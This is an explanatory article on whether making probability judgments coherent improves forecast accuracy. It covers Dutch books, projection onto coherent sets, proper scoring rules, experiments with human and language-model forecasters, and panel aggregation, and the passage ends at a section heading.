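# Does Making Probability Judgments Coherent Improve Forecast Accuracy?

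## What is coherence, and when can it be imposed?

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced every number in it. Suppose a judge (the field's word for any person or model that states a probability) gives a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold until the end of the year, and also gives a 60% chance that it will break down before then. These probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 120%. Exactly one of the two outcomes will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

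People often contradict themselves in this way, and so do language models. One can spot these contradictions before the outcome is known. For example, two forecasts about a catastrophe from artificial intelligence later this century may go unchecked for decades, but comparing them reveals any contradiction immediately. Users of forecasts, however, want accuracy, which is how close the stated probabilities are to what happens, or to the correct probability where it is known. Whether removing a contradiction improves accuracy depends on how and when one removes it. One can prevent it during elicitation, the process of getting a probability from a person or a model, which includes the wording, order and answer format of the questions. One can also correct the numbers afterwards by calculation, or treat the contradiction as a hint that this judge knows less than others do.

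### Four rules and how to break them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the three axioms of probability theory: no probability is negative, a certain truth has probability 1, and if two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Four working rules follow from these axioms and the definition of conditional probability (the chance of one thing given another). The second rule refers to a partition, which is a list of possibilities of which exactly one must occur.

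| Rule | Numbers that break it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites sum to 1 | Ceasefire holds 60%, breaks down 60% | The total is 120% |
| A partition sums to 1 | Three candidates for one post: 50%, 40%, 30% | The total is 120% |
| A narrower event is never likelier than a wider one that contains it | Team wins the final 95%, reaches the final 55% | Every win in the final is also an appearance in it |
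| A whole equals its weighted parts (the law of total probability) | Recession 30%; government falls if there is a recession 80%, if there is none 40%; government falls 70% | The parts give 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52% |

The last breach is the hardest to spot. Seventy percent lies comfortably between 40% and 80%, and only the multiplication gives it away.

Expertise only partly protects against incoherence. At a congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982, where most participants were professional analysts, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for both events. Different people answered the two questions, so no single analyst contradicted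 himself, but the second group rated the combination more than three times as likely as the first group rated the suspension.

### Why judgments contradict each other

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Unpacking a possibility into named parts raises its judged probability, while unpacking its alternatives lowers it. In one experiment, participants gave a 58% probability that a death in the United States has a natural cause. Other participants gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, which total 73% even though they cover the same deaths.

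Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for the two answers to a yes-or-no question sum to about 100% on average, and that the total exceeds 100% when the possibilities are divided more finely. The ceasefire judge's total would therefore be unusual as an average, but it is quite ordinary for one person, since an average of 100% can include one person at 120% and another at 80%.

Random error can produce much of the same pattern. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, model a person who estimates an event's probability by recalling past episodes and counting those in which it occurred. The person misreads each episode with the same small probability *d*, whether or not the event occurred. If the error-free estimate would be *P*, the average estimate is *P* + *d* − 2*dP*. Estimates for rare events are too high on average because there are more absences to misread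 as occurrences than occurrences to misread as absences. With six equally likely possibilities and a 5% misreading rate, each should get 16.7% but gets 20% on average, so the six sum to 120%. In general, estimates for a partition of *n* parts sum on average to 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*, which equals 1 when there are two parts. Because the excess is in the average estimate, asking again or asking more people does not remove it.

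To test the model, Costello and Watts looked for combinations of judgments in which the errors should cancel. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus that of B, minus the probability of both and minus the probability of at least one, must equal zero. In two experiments people's separate estimates were biased, yet this combination averaged close to zero. If people relied on rules of thumb that ignore probability theory, the four biases would have to offset one another by luck, so the result is good evidence that noise plays a part. But misreading cannot explain unpacking, the effect at the centre of support theory, in which the answer to a single question rises just because its description is more detailed.

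In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) discuss the noise model and a rival theory, the Bayesian Sampler. In the Bayesian Sampler, a person draws a sample of cases from memory and combines it with a prior expectation. The same prior is used in every judgment, so every answer is pulled toward it. Zhu and Griffiths revisited both theories because language models' answers showed patterns similar to people's.

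### Accuracy is a separate matter

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) uses probabilities of 60% and 90% for a pair of nested events. For the team in the table, these could be the probabilities that it wins the final and that it reaches the final. If the team reaches the final and loses, the squared errors are (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and their average is 0.185. A judge who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

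Squaring the differences gives judges an incentive to report what they believe. A judge who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 from announcing 60% and 0.2425 from announcing 65%. With absolute differences, the same exaggeration lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. This matters when comparing studies because some, including *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023), report absolute error, and an improvement in absolute error need not be an improvement in Brier score.

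A coherent forecaster can still be very inaccurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Every probability this forecaster states is 0 or 1, and all of them fit one distribution, so no further question will expose a contradiction. In the earlier example with three candidates, a forecaster who is certain that C will win has a Brier score of 0.67 if A wins. One who gave A, B and C 60%, 30% and 30% scores 0.11, despite breaking the partition rule.

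Accuracy leads to coherence more reliably than the reverse. Collins and colleagues point out that someone who knows all the answers will be coherent, because correct answers cannot contradict each other. But a judge can also be coherent without knowing much. One who says 50% to everything passes every test on opposites, and fails only when asked about three rival candidates, whose chances then add up to 150%. Predd and colleagues proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better however events turn out, but a forecast can be coherent without being that better one.

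### Two ways to measure incoherence

Some contradictions are worse than others, and researchers measure their size in two main ways.

One measure of incoherence is the distance from the stated numbers to the nearest coherent set. For the ceasefire judge, that set is 50% and 50%. Each number has to move by 0.10, so the straight-line distance is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. Collins and colleagues use this measure. Calculating it also produces a repaired set of numbers. Coherentization means changing stated probabilities into a coherent set by calculation. Projection is the kind that moves them to the nearest coherent set, usually by squared distance. When the rules involve only adding and subtracting, there is exactly one nearest set. Conditional probabilities make the calculation harder because the judge's answers have to be multiplied together, and Collins and colleagues had to repair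 conditional and unconditional estimates separately to keep it manageable.

The other way to measure incoherence is in money. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the stated probabilities that loses the forecaster money whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. The ceasefire judge should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the ceasefire holds, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it breaks down. An opponent who sells both collects $1.20 and pays out $1, making a certain profit of 20 cents on a total stake of $2, or 10 cents per dollar staked.

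The 0.10 is also the amount by which each of the judge's numbers had to move. Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per unit staked always equals the distance to the nearest coherent set, if distance is measured by the largest change to any single number. In one of their examples, a language model gave 40.00% to a stock return between minus one and zero standard deviations, 38.33% to a return between zero and plus one, and 81.67% to a return anywhere in the combined range. The two parts sum to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the whole. By buying a third of a unit on each part and selling a third of a unit on the whole, an opponent makes about 0.011, a third of the gap, whatever the return turns out to be.

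Straight-line distance adds up many small contradictions, while guaranteed profit depends on the worst exploitable one, so the two measures can rank judges differently. Suppose one judge assigns 60% to both "yes" and "no" on each of ten unrelated questions, while a second is coherent on nine of them and assigns 70% to both answers on the tenth. The first judge is more incoherent by straight-line distance (0.45 against 0.28), but the second is more incoherent by guaranteed profit (0.20 against 0.10).

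Neither number is a forecast of real losses. A judge can decline to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and an opponent could reverse the bets, giving the incoherent judge a certain gain. The measures also depend on the choice of questions. Adding questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a comparison between two judges is fair only if both answered the same questions.

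### Where one can intervene

Coherence can be either forced or encouraged during elicitation. A hard constraint is an answer form or market rule that accepts only coherent numbers. In experiments that Collins and colleagues reanalysed, participants used a slider to estimate the probability that a turtle belonged to each of two species, and setting one species to 20% automatically set the other to 80%. A nudge is a layout, reminder, feedback or training that encourages coherence without requiring it. Examples include putting related questions next to each other and adding a line of text reminding the judge that the answers should total 100%.

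After a judge has answered, an analyst can coherentize the answers without consulting the judge again. An analyst with several judges can also use coherence weighting, which averages their answers and gives more weight to judges who contradict themselves less. Analysts often use both methods. Collins and colleagues coherentized every judge's answers by projection before weighting them, so that any gain from the weighting would not simply be a gain from coherentizing.

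Developers can also train a language model until the answers it gives in separate conversations agree. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using guaranteed Dutch-book profit as the training signal, because it gives an exact score for a whole set of answers and can be calculated without knowing the outcomes.

All of these methods can produce coherent numbers, but the numbers differ. Projection turns the ceasefire judge's 60% and 60% into 50% and 50%. A linked slider gives 60% and 40% if the judge sets the chance of holding first and stops there, and 40% and 60% if the judge starts with the chance of a breakdown. After a reminder, the judge might reconsider and settle on 75% and 25%. Suppose the ceasefire holds. The original pair has a Brier score of 0.26 and the projected pair scores 0.25. The slider's pair scores either 0.16 or 0.36, which is worse than the original, depending only on the order of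 the questions. Only projection improves on the original whether or not the ceasefire holds, and here it does so by 0.01. We therefore can't use a proof about projection to justify sliders, or a slider's failure in an experiment to reject projection.

Evidence about coherent judges also doesn't apply to answer forms that make judges coherent. Coherence weighting relies on differences in how consistent judges are without help. Collins and colleagues found that it worked better when dozens of unrelated questions separated the related ones. Their explanation is that a person who knows who first walked on the moon will answer consistently without trying, whereas a person who is guessing would have to remember the earlier guesses. If the questions appear side by side, the guesser can make the numbers add up too. An answer form that makes every individual coherent may therefore weaken the signal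 that the weighting uses. Collins and colleagues call for experiments that vary elicitation, repair and weighting together, and note that few exist.

When a model is trained with a reward for coherence alone, greater coherence is not by itself evidence that the model has become more accurate. A forecaster who is certain of a 150% rise would earn the full reward, even if such a rise is very unlikely.

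## Does theory guarantee that removing incoherence improves accuracy?

Theory guarantees an improvement when an analyst replaces a judge's incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set, but not when the judge has to give coherent answers in the first place.

The guarantee rests on a theorem that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a lower total penalty however events turn out. According to *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (Kelley, 2020), Bruno de Finetti proved this for the Brier score in 1974. Predd and colleagues extended the theorem to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if judges expect the lowest penalty only when they report exactly what they believe, and continuous if a tiny change in a stated probability never makes the penalty jump. Under such a rule, any replacement for a coherent set gets a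 higher total penalty in at least one possible outcome.

A judge gives a team a 95% chance of winning the final and a 55% chance of reaching it. Predd and colleagues compare this pair with 60% for winning and 90% for reaching the final. The table adds the coherent pair nearest to the judge's, 75% for both, and shows total squared errors, which are the Brier score multiplied by the number of questions.

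| What happens | 95% and 55% (incoherent) | 60% and 90% (coherent) | 75% and 75% (nearest coherent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team wins the final | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Team reaches the final and loses | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Team does not reach the final | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent pairs score better than the incoherent one in every row. Neither coherent pair scores better than the other in every row, so the theorem doesn't determine which of the two to prefer.

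The theorem applies to a finite list of questions. Kelley gives an example with infinitely many questions in which another forecast is more accurate than a coherent one whatever happens, but every real questionnaire is finite.

### Why the nearest coherent set always scores better

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. The ceasefire judge's two answers give a point on a square, with the chance that the ceasefire holds on one axis and the chance that it breaks down on the other. The judge said 60% for both, so the point is (0.6, 0.6). The correct answers are (1, 0) if the ceasefire holds and (0, 1) if it breaks down. The total squared error is the squared straight-line distance from the judge's point to the corner that matches the outcome. The coherent points, whose coordinates sum to 1, form the line between these two corners.

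With three questions the square becomes a cube, and with more it becomes a higher-dimensional cube. Each possible outcome is still a corner. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these corners, with the probabilities of the outcomes as weights. They form a convex region, which means that a straight line between any two coherent forecasts stays inside it.

Let *f* be the judge's point, *g* the nearest coherent point and *v* the corner that comes true. Draw the triangle between them. The angle at *g* must be at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from *g* toward *v* would stay inside the region and end up closer to *f*, and then *g* would not have been the nearest point. By Pythagoras, a triangle with a right angle at *g* has

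(distance from *f* to *v*)² = (distance from *g* to *v*)² + (distance from *f* to *g*)²,

and with a wider angle the left side is larger still. The left side is the judge's original error, and the first term on the right is the error after projection. Projection therefore lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance that it moves the numbers. This works for every corner, so nobody needs to know the outcome first.

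For the ceasefire judge, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the total error falls from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not the ceasefire holds. In the football example, each number moves by 0.2, so the error must fall by at least 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It falls by exactly 0.08 if the team wins the final or never reaches it, and by 0.48 if the team reaches the final and loses.

For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that they derive from the scoring rule, and the same inequality holds. The other half of the theorem follows from properness. A coherent judge's numbers match some assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes, and under that assignment they have a lower expected penalty than any other numbers. A replacement that did at least as well in every outcome would have an expected penalty at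 least as low, so no such replacement exists.

The guaranteed gain is often small. If a judge's answers to a question and its opposite total 110%, projection improves the Brier score by 0.0025. The improvement is 0.01 for a total of 120% and 0.04 for a total of 140%. No other coherent pair guarantees the ceasefire judge a larger gain than projection does, because any coherent pair other than 50% and 50% has a total error above 0.50 in one of the two outcomes.

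### Dividing by the total is a different repair

When probabilities that should add up to 100% add up to more, a common shortcut is to divide each one by the total. This doesn't guarantee a better Brier score. Suppose a judge gives 80% to an event and 40% to its opposite. Dividing by 1.2 gives 67% and 33%, and if the event occurs, the total squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Projection subtracts 10 percentage points from each number, giving 70% and 30%, which lowers the error by 0.02 whether or not the event occurs.

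Division can still be a good choice. If the event fails to occur, division cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.89, far more than projection does. Its average error is lower than projection's whenever the event's true probability is below about 68%, halfway between 67% and 70%, but the analyst doesn't know the true probability.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows that division is also a kind of projection, but with a different measure of distance. For a partition, projection using squared distance adds the same amount to every number, as long as none falls below zero. Projection using the generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, multiplies every number by the same factor. This divergence also corresponds to a proper scoring rule. For a partition, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened,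 plus the sum of the stated probabilities, minus 1.

| Probabilities for the event and its opposite | Squared error if it occurs | Squared error if it fails | Logarithmic penalty if it occurs | Logarithmic penalty if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% (original) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| 70% and 30% (subtraction) | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 67% and 33% (division) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

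Subtraction is certain to improve the score under squared error but can worsen it under the logarithmic penalty, and the reverse is true of division. To be certain of beating the original, the event's probability must lie between 68.4% and 70.7% under squared error, and between 65.5% and 67.3% under the logarithmic penalty. These ranges don't overlap, so no coherent pair is certain to beat the original under both.

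The problem extends beyond this example. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, looked for a repair that would improve a forecast under a whole family of such distance measures at once, and found that one exists only under very restrictive conditions. The result also complicates a philosophical use of the theorem. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued from accuracy that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. A critic can reply that no single replacement for 80% and 40% is better by every proper score. Joyce's defenders can answer that the original beliefs are still flawed because under each score some other set is better, even if that set differs from score to score. The practical lesson for forecasters is to choose the repair that fits the rule that will be used to score their forecasts.

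Some of the experiments on human judges report absolute error, which is not a proper score, and projection can increase it whatever the outcome. Suppose a judge gives each of three candidates 20%, and one of the three must win. Projection raises each to 33%. The total absolute error then rises from 1.20 to 1.33 whoever wins, while the total squared error falls from 0.72 to 0.67.

The choice of repair also matters when an analyst combines judges, because the result can depend on whether the analyst repairs or averages first. In Pettigrew's example, an epidemiologist, Amira, gives 50% to a flu pandemic and 10% to no pandemic, while her colleague Benito gives 20% and 60%. The counterpart of subtraction is to add 20 points to each of Amira's numbers and 10 to each of Benito's, which gives 70% and 30% for her and 30% and 70% for him. The average for a pandemic is then 50%, the same as if the analyst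 had averaged first. With division, which divides each judge's numbers by their total, repairing first gives 54% and averaging first gives 50%. Pettigrew proves that linear averaging and squared-distance repair always give the same result in either order. Division has the same property when the analyst combines judges with a weighted geometric average, which multiplies their probabilities.

### One forecast can get worse while the total improves

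The theorem applies to the whole set of answers, but a user often cares about one of them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it can't be more likely. Projection moves both forecasts to 45%.

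The total squared error falls by 0.105 if the candidate wins by between 1% and 5%, and by 0.005 otherwise. But if the candidate doesn't win by at least 1%, the error on the 1% question rises from 0.16 to about 0.20. Projection can also move a forecast away from the true probability. If the true probabilities were 50% and 40%, it brought both forecasts closer to them, but if they were 40% and 30%, it changed a first forecast that was exactly right.

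Yuan and colleagues point out that any projection that ignores which forecast is better supported runs this risk. Their method therefore has a language model read the reasoning behind both forecasts before changing them.

No method is certain to remove the risk, because a single probability between 0 and 100% for an uncertain event is coherent on its own, and no other forecast scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. However, an analyst can give the important question more weight, since Predd and colleagues' theorem also allows a different scoring rule for each question. If the 1% question counts nine times as much as the other, the projection moves both forecasts to 41%, and the guarantee then applies to the weighted total.

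Small probabilities need particular care because projection by squared distance can reduce them to zero. Suppose a judge assigns 90%, 60% and 5% to three possibilities, exactly one of which must occur. Projection changes these to 65%, 35% and 0%. The total squared error falls whichever possibility occurs, but if the third one does, the repaired forecast receives an infinite penalty under a logarithmic score.

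### A better coherent set exists, but will the judge choose it?

In all these cases, an analyst had every number and calculated the replacement. An answer form such as the linked slider instead keeps the judge's first number and fills in the other. If the ceasefire judge starts with 60% for holding, the form fills in 40% for breaking down. If the ceasefire then breaks down, the total squared error is 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the original incoherent pair.

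The theorem guarantees that some better coherent set exists, but not that a judge who has to be coherent will choose it. In this example, a coherent pair beats 60% and 60% in both outcomes only if it puts the chance of the ceasefire holding between 49% and 51%. Any other coherent pair does worse in one of the two outcomes. The range is even narrower for milder contradictions. For a judge at 55% and 55%, it is about half a percentage point wide.

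Whether the form improves accuracy depends on what the judge knows. The form's 60% and 40% beat the original pair on average if the true chance that the ceasefire holds is above 50%. A well-informed judge whose first answer is on the correct side of 50% will therefore gain accuracy from the form, and a misinformed judge will lose it. Projection uses the judge's answers to both questions, whereas the form asks only one.

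A judge who has to be coherent might also do better than projection, if noticing the contradiction prompts a second look at the evidence. The improvement would then come from the extra thought, and only experiments can show how well people or language models will think, because the geometry doesn't predict it.

### Conditional probabilities

The proof relied on the coherent region being convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that the region is always convex for unconditional probabilities. With conditional probabilities it may not be convex, because the coherence rules then require multiplying probabilities.

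When judgments include conditional probabilities, the set of coherent judgments is not convex, so the average of two coherent judges' answers can be incoherent. Suppose one judge puts the probability of a recession at 20%, the probability that the government falls if there is a recession at 80%, and the probability of both at 16%. Another judge answers 80%, 20% and 16%. Both are coherent, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Their average is 50%, 50% and 16%, which is incoherent because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

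Projection, which replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, can reduce accuracy when one of the forecasts is conditional. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a recession, a 50% chance that the government falls if there is a recession, and a 16% chance of both, the nearest coherent set is about 47%, 47% and 22%. The conditional forecast is scored only if a recession comes. If one comes and the government survives it, projection raises the total squared error from 0.53 to 0.55.

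Here, the coherent set 47.5%, 45% and 21.4% scores better than the original answers in all three possible outcomes, though only narrowly in some. But it isn't the nearest coherent set by straight-line distance. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply when an analyst projects conditional forecasts in the ordinary way, though doing so may still help in practice.

### Going only part of the way

Judges with many opinions can rarely make all of them coherent, and analysts have similar difficulty. Thirty yes-or-no events can combine in more than a billion ways. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that finding the nearest coherent set of probabilities is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. This is hard because checking coherence includes checking whether complicated logical statements can all be true together.

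Their solution is to repair one small group of related forecasts at a time, cycling through the groups repeatedly. No step moves the forecasts further from any fully coherent set of forecasts. Each possible outcome, written as zeros and ones, is one such set, so the total squared error never rises, even if the analyst stops early. The result may still contain contradictions that show up only across several groups.

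De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, ask more generally whether it is better to be less incoherent, and show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. For squared error, one such way is to move all or part of the way straight toward the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Moving halfway gives three quarters of the guaranteed gain. If the ceasefire judge moves from 60% and 60% to 55% and 55%, the total error falls from 0.52 to 0.505, and moving on to 50% and 50% reduces it by only another 0.005.

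Other ways of becoming less incoherent can increase the error. Suppose the judge keeps 60% for the ceasefire holding but lowers the probability of it breaking down from 60% to 45%. The total drops from 120% to 105%, but if the ceasefire breaks down, the error rises from 0.52 to 0.66. The result also doesn't let us rank different people's accuracy by their coherence. A judge who gives 90% and 15% is less incoherent than one who gives 60% for both, but does far worse if the ceasefire breaks down.

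The philosopher Julia Staffel shows in *Unsettled Thoughts* that an incoherent person can always move toward coherence in some way that both improves accuracy and reduces exposure to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Konek argues in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that Staffel's strategy needs a small correction.

These gains may not last once new evidence arrives. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, can make an incoherent person more incoherent, depending on what they observe. Suppose our judge, who gives 60% both to the ceasefire holding and to it failing, expects troop movements with 60% probability if it will hold and 40% if it won't, and puts the overall probability of troop movements at 60%. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching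 conditional probability and divides by the overall one. If troops move, the judge ends up at 60% and 40%, which is coherent. If they don't, the judge ends up at 60% and 90%, which is more incoherent than before. The judge follows the same rule in both cases, so if one person is more incoherent than another at a given moment, the difference may partly reflect luck.

### When the analyst imposes the wrong rule

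Real probabilities always obey the rules of probability, but an analyst can apply a rule where it doesn't belong. Suppose a judge gives three candidates a 30%, 25% and 20% chance of winning, leaving 25% for anyone else. The analyst wrongly believes that nobody else can win, and adds 8.3 points to each forecast to bring the total to 100%. If a fourth candidate wins, this adjustment raises the total squared error of the three forecasts from 0.19 to 0.34.

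Mohri and colleagues work out how much error of this kind projection can tolerate. They study a language model that should give the same distribution of answers to prompts with the same meaning, and they call that agreement "coherence". But their main theorem covers any requirement whose region contains its boundary and has no dents. If the true probabilities satisfy the requirement, projection brings the model closer to them by at least the distance it moves the model.

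For example, suppose a model gives an event 70% under one wording and 50% under another, and users choose the two wordings equally often. Projection changes both forecasts to 60%. If the true probability is 80%, the total squared distance from the truth falls from 0.10 to 0.08. This theorem measures error against the true probabilities, which nobody observes, rather than against actual outcomes, as de Finetti's theorem does.

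Projection can still help if the truth only nearly satisfies the requirement. Under Mohri and colleagues' condition for squared error, the truth must be less than half as far from the required region as the forecast is. In the election example, the judge's total fell 25 points short of 100%, so adding the missing points improves the forecast on average only if outsiders have less than a 12.5% chance of winning. The same test applies to rewordings. Questions about an event "in 2027" and "within a year" may look equivalent but have different true answers, so an analyst should ask how different those answers could be before making the forecasts equal.

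A developer projecting a real model also has to estimate the projection from a sample of prompts. Mohri and colleagues' most general bound for this case guarantees an improvement only if the full projection would move the model by more than half of its original distance from the truth, plus a margin for sampling error. They prove a more direct guarantee under a stronger mathematical assumption, which squared error satisfies.

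## Do human forecasts improve when they are made coherent afterwards?

Human forecasts do improve when they are made coherent afterwards. In five sets of real forecasts, making each judge's answers coherent lowered the average Brier score by 9% to 19%. The best-known figure, a 61% cut in the errors of British intelligence analysts, comes from a puzzle with a computable answer, and the same adjustment would have improved random numbers almost as much.

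### Merging a panel into one coherent forecast

Most of the experiments use the coherent approximation principle, which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). They had in mind a panel of experts who assess different but overlapping events. The panel's combined judgments can be incoherent even when each expert's own judgments are coherent.

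An analyst collects all the probabilities that the judges have stated and writes down the constraints that connect the events. For example, a recession and a fall of the government together can't be more likely than either one alone. The analyst then finds the coherent set of probabilities that minimises the sum of the squared changes to all the stated numbers. With one judge, this is ordinary projection. With several judges, this also resolves their disagreements by giving each event a single probability.

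Predd and colleagues give an example with three judges, each of whom skips one question. The table applies the example's numbers to a recession and the fall of the government.

| Event | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 75% | 60% | no answer | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Government falls | 20% | no answer | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Both | no answer | 40% | 0% | 20% | 15% |

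Each judge is coherent, but the average probability they give to both events happening is twice the average probability they give to the government falling. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* (2008) points out that plain averaging requires judges to be coherent and to answer every question. The approximation principle requires neither, so judges can skip events they know nothing about.

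*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) merges expert forecasts using a form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of squared distance.

### Repairing small groups in turn

The exact calculation is impractical for large panels, so Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting those that worsen the result. The search still took hours for a panel of reasonable size.

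Predd and colleagues' method, which repairs small groups of forecasts in turn, is much faster because people rarely judge very complicated events. Most forecasts concern one basic event, such as a stock beating the market, or a combination of two. The method groups each basic event with its opposite, and each combination with its two parts, so no group contains more than three forecasts. Repairing one group can make another incoherent because groups share forecasts, so the computer has to cycle through them repeatedly.

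The size of the groups is a compromise. The method reduces to plain averaging if each group holds only the different judges' answers about a single event, and it becomes the exact calculation if one group holds all the answers.

With groups of three or fewer, merging 1,598 forecasts related to stocks took about ten seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The shortcut was almost as accurate as the exact calculation. When Predd and colleagues repaired each stock forecaster's answers separately, the average Brier score was 0.273 with the shortcut, 0.272 with the exact calculation and 0.276 with simulated annealing.

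### Five sets of real forecasts

The stock forecasts came from business students at Rice University in Houston. Predd and colleagues also used Rice students' forecasts of economic indicators, basketball fans' forecasts of two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners' forecasts of local house prices and pollution. Each of the 160 participants judged 34 events, of which ten were basic and 24 were combinations such as "A and not B". The test used real forecasts with known outcomes. The table shows the average judge's Brier score.

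| Subject | Judges | Original answers | Each judge coherentized | Plain average of judges | Coherent merger of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

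Theory already implied that making the forecasts coherent would lower these scores, so only the size of the gains is new information. If the gains were no larger than the guaranteed minimum, a typical answer must have moved by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points. Contradictions that large are possible, but Predd and colleagues don't report how far the answers moved, so it is unclear how much of the gain exceeds the minimum.

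An earlier experiment has the same limitation. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) asked undergraduates for the probabilities of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent probabilities. The nearest coherent probabilities were reliably more accurate than the students' own under a squared-error score, as one would expect from the mathematics.

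Forecasts can also improve by a large percentage and still be poor. The stock forecasters and the homeowners scored worse than 0.250, the score for answering 50% to everything, both before and after coherentizing. Only pooling the judges' forecasts brought either group below 0.250, and for stocks a plain average wasn't enough.

The coherent merger beat the plain average by 0.041 for stocks and by no more than 0.015 for the other question sets, probably because the stock questions drew on 30 basic events and the others on ten. Two stock forecasters would seldom have answered the same question, so there were few answers to average. Coherent merging also uses each forecaster's answers to related questions.

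A second measure, called slope, gives better evidence that coherentizing does more than the mathematics guarantees. Slope is the average probability judges gave to events that happened, minus the average they gave to events that didn't. Projection can improve the Brier score without changing the slope. For example, moving the ceasefire judge's answers from 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% leaves the slope at zero. But coherentizing each judge's answers raised the slope in all five data sets, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners.

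Some of that increase probably reflects corrected logic more than knowledge of stocks or houses. "A and B" comes true less often than "A or B", so a judge who rates the two in the wrong order will become more accurate after any repair that corrects the order. A user who cares only about the basic events may therefore gain less accuracy than these averages suggest.

Merging the whole panel's forecasts improved the Brier score further in all five sets, but in four of them the slope was lower than after making each judge's forecasts coherent separately. Averaging tends to pull forecasts toward the middle, which protects against large errors but also narrows the gap between the forecasts for events that happen and those for events that don't.

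### Half a million election forecasts

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) reports the largest test, which used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people forecasting the 2008 US presidential election. It compared two versions of the coherent approximation principle, one that treated everyone equally and one that gave more weight to people who seemed more credible. The weighted version was significantly more accurate and took about as long to run.

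These were forecasts of a real event, but the comparison can't show whether making forecasts coherent helped, since both versions did that. For the same reason, the guarantee behind projection doesn't explain the difference, so the extra accuracy had to come from the weights. *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* (Wang, Kulkarni and Poor, 2009) had already proposed giving more coherent judges larger weights.

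Pooled forecasts could easily have beaten individual raw forecasts even without being made coherent, because pooling alone can greatly improve accuracy when the crowd is large and politically mixed. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* analysed predictions of state results by more than 19,000 survey respondents. Supporters of each candidate overrated that candidate's chances, but these biases largely cancelled out, and the group's predictions beat both the prediction market Intrade and FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts.

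### Fifty intelligence analysts

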